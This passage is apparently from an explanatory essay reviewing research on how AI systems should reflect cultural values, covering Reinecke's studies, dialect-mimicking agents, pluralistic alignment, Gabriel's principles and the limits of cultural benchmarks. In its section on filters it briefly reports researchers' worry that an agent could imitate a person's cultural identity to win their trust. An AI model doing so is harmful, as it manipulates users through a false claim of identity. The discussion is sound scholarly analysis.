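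The method also doesn't distinguish between motives. People might pass an onion out of generosity, out of curiosity or to stop the bot's calls for help, and the program would record a value in each case. The researchers didn't ask participants about their intentions. Participants' pay didn't depend on how many soups they made, so they gave up only points by being generous. The researchers accept that the gap between the groups might have been different with real money at stake.

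### Learned prejudice and filters

Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system using their method could learn a community's stereotypes and discrimination, as children acquire racial biases from watching adults. They also worry that someone could use the method to build an agent that imitates a person's cultural identity to win their trust, and that software could do this on a scale no human could.

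To guard against prejudice, they suggest two filters. One would check what the system learns from, and the other would block behaviour that is discriminatory or breaks the laws or principles of the society where the system operates. They didn't build or test either filter.

The filters are hard to reconcile with the reason for the project. Rajesh Rao said in the university's announcement that developers shouldn't hard-code universal values into AI, because cultures have values of their own. But someone has to hard-code a filter against discrimination, and that filter expresses a value. If it follows local law, it will permit whatever prejudice the law permits, and if it follows a stricter standard, someone outside the culture may have chosen that standard. The proposal makes more sense if a system learns some values, such as how much to share, and its developers set a few fixed limits. Oliveira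 and colleagues don't say which values belong in each group.

Filters also do little to prevent imitation, since an impostor would leave them out. The researchers call for more study of when cultural mimicry helps or harms, and for safeguards against abuse.

Rajesh Rao suggested that a company could train its model on a culture's values before launching it there. This would leave the company in charge of adaptation. A month before the paper came out, Reinecke had said she no longer believed in that arrangement. The paper's optimism is therefore better evidence of her co-authors' hopes than of her own current view.

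### Whether people want AI to sound like them

Two studies Reinecke co-wrote asked people how they felt about AI that imitates their way of speaking. For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, all in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI agent offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. The researchers counted how often participants accepted the help instead of relying on their memory.

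Speakers of African American English accepted help slightly more often from the standard-English agent (an effect of 0.12 standard deviations). They also trusted it more (0.19), found it less frustrating (0.21) and clearly preferred it overall (0.44). Speakers of Queer slang had no clear preference. They felt more personally connected to the agent that used slang (0.23) but also found it more frustrating (0.25). According to the abstract, both groups relied more on the standard-English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for speakers of Queer slang.

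Participants' comments help explain the split. One enjoyed it when the agent said "diva", while another thought the slang mocked LGBT people. Some speakers of African American English found the imitation fake, and one objected to an AI using the dialect if its programmer wasn't Black. Others called the dialect itself improper English. The preference for standard English therefore partly reflects what people have learned to expect from professional speech, and is not always a considered objection to mimicry.

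The result for African American English is more striking because Basoah and colleagues' statistics included only participants who thought the agent had used the dialect successfully, which excluded some of those most likely to dislike it. However, GPT-4 had written the phrases in advance, and for the slang it copied celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. Each reply was a single remark that did not answer the question. People might feel differently about a better imitation or a casual conversation.

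For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans at length and watched them use writing tools. Each participant wrote gossip as if texting a best friend, and the researchers had ChatGPT continue the message in the same style. One participant gave ChatGPT an "A for effort". Another called the attempt "almost disrespectful" and compared its language to that of films from the 1970s.

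But the participants were also unhappy with tools that ignored their language, such as autocorrect that changed their slang and spellcheckers that underlined their names as mistakes. One woman concluded that the software "wasn't built for us". Many still valued these tools for making their emails sound professional. A few thought AI should be able to converse in African American English, and even the participant who had found ChatGPT disrespectful thought it might sometimes do so, if it avoided stereotypes. The study had thirteen participants, recruited partly through the lead researcher's own contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. It does show that someone who wants AI to understand a dialect may still resent hearing AI imitate it.

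An AI system can adapt to users without claiming an identity, as when a spellchecker recognizes a Black user's name or a model can recognize why Sarah's left hand might offend. The objections in both studies were to a machine that claimed an identity. Neither study covers agents like those in the cooking game, which take on a group's supposed values. Users would find that kind of adaptation harder to notice than slang.

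Rao and colleagues had warned that people might see too much adaptation as manipulative, and Globe.AI also treats how far to adapt as an open question. It proposes letting users state their own cultural values, much as they would with the "steerable" models other researchers propose, or refuse some adaptations. A system then wouldn't need to guess a person's values from a dialect or a country, but users would have to put their norms into words and trust a company with them. MOCCA already had an editor where people could correct its information about their background. Reinecke and Bernstein turned off such refinements for their 2011 experiment, so its results can't show whether that control made a difference.

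## Other answers to whose values AI should follow

Reinecke's proposals start from culture. Other researchers start from the range of opinion on a question, fair ways of choosing principles, or the individual user, and AI companies publish their own principles. The question of whether it is rude to eat with your left hand shows how these approaches differ.

### Three forms of pluralism

Developers usually have people compare a chatbot's answers, then train the model towards the average preference. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats disagreement between people as noise. They propose "pluralistic alignment" instead and define three forms of it. Several of the researchers worked at Reinecke's university, including Jillian Fisher, who led the experiment on biased chatbots with Reinecke.

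An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If asked about using the left hand, the model would explain that many Indians consider it rude and many people elsewhere don't mind. Users see the disagreement and can decide for themselves. But someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model will present a fringe view as a serious alternative. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to give Overton-pluralistic answers.

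A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. It receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a value or a school of thought, and its answer must follow from that attribute. If the user says the dinner is in Delhi, the model advises her to use her right hand. Someone must decide which attributes to allow, and a broad one such as "Indian" can reduce a varied population to a stereotype.

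A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does:

probability that the model gives an answer = share of the population that gives it

If a model matched the opinions of a population in which 70% considered using the left hand rude, it would give that answer in about 70 of every 100 conversations. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but a dinner guest asks only once and might get the minority's answer. The model would also repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. And it is unclear which population a chatbot with users everywhere should match.

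Reinecke's work on adaptation is closest to the steerable form. MOCCA and NormAd both supply a cultural context and check whether the result fits it, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes cultural alignment and personalization as steering. *NLPositionality* partly resembles the distributional form, because it advises researchers to keep annotators' disagreements visible. But it compares group averages, which Sorensen and colleagues advise against. An average of "okay" can hide wide disagreement, as it did in the non-binary volunteers' ratings.

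Reinecke traces the narrowness of language models to the English text they learn from. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) identifies another cause in the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, which also makes them worse at adopting perspectives and at matching a population's answers. Sorensen found that a further round of training on more than 40 datasets often improved both abilities, even on new data. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from a stage of training that companies could change without collecting a vast amount of new text.

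All three forms describe how a model should behave, regardless of who builds it. They don't accommodate Reinecke's current view that more communities should develop technology for themselves.

### Fair principles

Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives to allow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), had already asked how to make such choices fairly. He argues that even if somebody discovered the one true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone, because thoughtful people reach different conclusions about how to live. Building the theory into powerful AI would therefore impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept, perhaps for different reasons.

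Gabriel considers three ways to find principles for AI. The first is to start from human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give AI more guidance but have less support. The second is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would demand safety and human control, and might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. The third is to combine people's actual views, by aggregating their preferences or by voting. Mathematical results since Condorcet show that no method of aggregation meets every reasonable condition, but a vote can give principles a legitimacy that good arguments alone cannot.

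Gabriel's principles would leave customs such as table manners to the people who practice them, so they conflict with Reinecke's proposals only where a custom violates a principle. He also shares her worry about who takes part, citing a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found broad agreement on principles such as fairness and privacy, but little participation from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

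### One published set of principles

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules came first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value within OpenAI's firm limits, and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

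One advantage of this approach is that anyone can read the document and criticize it. Another is that a company that relies on what users say doesn't have to guess their values from their nationality. For example, if a woman writes that she wants to impress her in-laws in Delhi, the AI has enough information to give her good advice about using her left hand.

But most requests leave a lot unspecified, and the model fills the gap with its defaults, which Zhang and colleagues found to lean secular and self-expressive. OpenAI also sets the limits itself. Publishing them makes them easier to contest, but it falls short of the public endorsement Gabriel has in mind, and it does little to address Reinecke's complaint that a handful of people decide how AI behaves.

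### Learning from the individual

A system could also ignore groups and learn what each person values. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this with Gabriel as a co-author. One language model read some of a person's ratings, for instance of how toxic a text was, and wrote a short description of the values behind them, such as "compassion and empathy". A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The team compared these predictions with those of models that had the person's demographic details, the original ratings or nothing at all:

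useful information = prediction error without the information − prediction error with it

On the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Demographic details usually added little, even when the model had all of them. The exception was an American political survey, where party affiliation predicted people's answers well.

Groups were still useful when the researchers sorted people by their values. On the political survey and a set of toxicity ratings, two such groups kept more than half of the useful information, and eight did about as well as individual descriptions. The groups worked less well on hate speech and moral judgements.

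These results support learning about each person individually over guessing from demographics, but they provide little evidence about differences between countries. The method also needs a record of each person's judgements, which raises privacy concerns that the team acknowledges.

Manners pose another problem. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that personal preferences alone cannot determine what is appropriate in social situations, because that also depends on relationships and shared expectations. The guest in Delhi may see nothing wrong with using her left hand, but she needs to know how her hosts will see it, and she could not learn that from even a perfect model of her own values.

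### Whether a group average is a fair guide to a person

Yao and colleagues built a dataset, Re3Culture, from the answers of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures. These figures are probably closer together than they would otherwise be, because chance makes small subgroups look more different than they are and because China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences. Culture still mattered, since a small random sample of a community's own members represented it better than people from another country did.

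In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) argue that developers reduce culture to fixed labels such as nationality, race and religion, when people continually create it in their dealings with one another. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch. The two movements are the same, but only the wink means something, and an observer needs the context to tell them apart.

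Orlowski and colleagues criticize the field in general, not Reinecke's papers, but their objection applies to some of those papers too. Globe.AI defines culture as dynamic and not tied to nations, and *NLPositionality* warns that averages can hide individual variation. Yet NormAd sorts customs by country, and each agent in the cooking game learned from one of two ethnic groups whose behaviour overlapped heavily. Reinecke and her co-authors define culture in a way that answers the objection, but their experiments do not yet follow that definition.

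The answer depends on what the system is meant to predict. A group's average can be a good guide to how a host will react but a poor guide to what a particular guest believes.

### Which norms may vary, and who sets the limit

In *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) distinguish norms, which are rules for behaviour in a given context, from values, which are broader ideals. They want models to learn more local norms, so that a chatbot doesn't suggest an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. They add that norms change, so a model trained mostly on text from before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

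Some customs involve basic rights, so it isn't always possible to let norms vary while keeping rights fixed. A rule that women eat after men, for example, concerns both table manners and equality. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that many customs govern home and family life, so they affect women most, and that the people who speak for a group are often its older men. She was writing about special rights for minority groups in liberal states, but her argument applies to any system that learns a culture from its dominant voices. NormAd, which relies on each country's dominant customs, has no way to represent dissenters.

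Yao and colleagues found a related problem when they had language models play members of each community. The models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. The answers also fit adults under 45 better than older people, so the people such a system overlooks won't always be the ones Okin worried about.

Oliveira and colleagues suggested a filter based on the laws or principles of the society where a system operates. Gabriel had already argued that local principles are not enough, because governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and some practices are oppressive even when most people support them. His alternative, a limit based on human rights, is the most developed answer, and Reinecke has proposed nothing comparable. It is still incomplete because human rights mainly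 concern what states owe individuals, and what they require of a chatbot is not obvious.

Individual choice could protect some dissenters. If a young woman can tell the system to disregard her community's customs, the system's cultural default matters less to her. That only works if she, rather than her family, her government or the company, controls the setting.

### Whether to read values from behaviour or ask people

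The cooking-game study inferred values from what people did. Gabriel had discussed inverse reinforcement learning five years earlier and concluded that using it still requires moral judgement. Someone must choose whose behaviour the program learns from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. What people do also doesn't establish what they ought to do, since a whole society can be mistaken. Oliveira and colleagues want filters because they accept part of this argument, but they don't explain how the people affected would choose the filters.

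Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they learn from people's choices between answers. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Yao and colleagues examined why people preferred one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even when the two answers differed most in values, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned such agreement. People may call an answer helpful partly because they agree with it, so values could influence their choices more than their explanations show, but developers can't tell how much from the choices alone.

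Asking people about their values in the abstract works little better. Participants' questionnaires predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language model that translated their answers into the questionnaire's categories may explain part of the failure, but priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to choosing their own path on law and social justice, and did the reverse on personal life decisions.

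Yao and colleagues therefore asked participants to rank the values at stake in a specific situation and then write a response. A judge model rated 95.3% of the responses as consistent with the rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still rated 84.5% as consistent, so the exact order seems to have mattered only sometimes.

This evidence favours asking people about particular cases over watching them or giving them a general survey. It supports Globe.AI's idea of letting users state their values, provided they can do so case by case. But stating a value is different from having a say in the design. Stańczak and colleagues want ways for the public to help decide models' objectives, and Reinecke's call for local development would go further, since the people affected would build the system themselves.

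### Whether current tests detect culture at all

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore change which country a model appeared closest to by reordering the answers. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular culture also produced erratic results, which weakens the case for steerable models.

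The study tests survey methods in general and uses models that are now old. It weakens one piece of Reinecke's evidence, her remark on Breaking Math that chatbots answer the World Values Survey like Westerners. It is weaker evidence against *NLPositionality* and NormAd, which use concrete situations, and against the work of Zhang and colleagues, who classified answers that models wrote freely. But those studies have not shown that their results would hold under every change of wording, and the audit of NormAd found that explaining a single answer option could change scores considerably.

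Even a stable test might measure the wrong thing. In *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025), Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman argue that research on language models and culture lacks a shared theory of culture and relies on stand-ins such as nationality, which makes its tests coarse and static. In *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), Saha, Pandey and Choudhury add that a high score shows only that a model knows the cultures in the test. People can form cultures around almost any combination of place, age, faith and interest, so no test can cover them all. They would rather test whether a model notices when it lacks cultural knowledge, keeps the conversation going and learns quickly. For example, such a model might ask where a dinner is being held before answering a question about eating with the left hand.

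Both papers criticize a whole field, including tests like NormAd. Rao and colleagues can reply that they separated applying a norm from knowing it, but their test cannot reward a model for asking a question.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one of the areas it studied, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed widely in how much they applied the intended values. A correct verdict about Sarah's dinner therefore wouldn't show that a model had understood why her hosts might mind.

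Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in particular interactions and is not a property of a model. They recommend that researchers observe real conversations and ask users from different backgrounds how they interpreted them. Such studies would catch misunderstandings that a multiple-choice test misses. But Reinecke's central complaint is that AI serves some populations better than others, and nobody could establish that from individual conversations without counting something and comparing the counts across populations.
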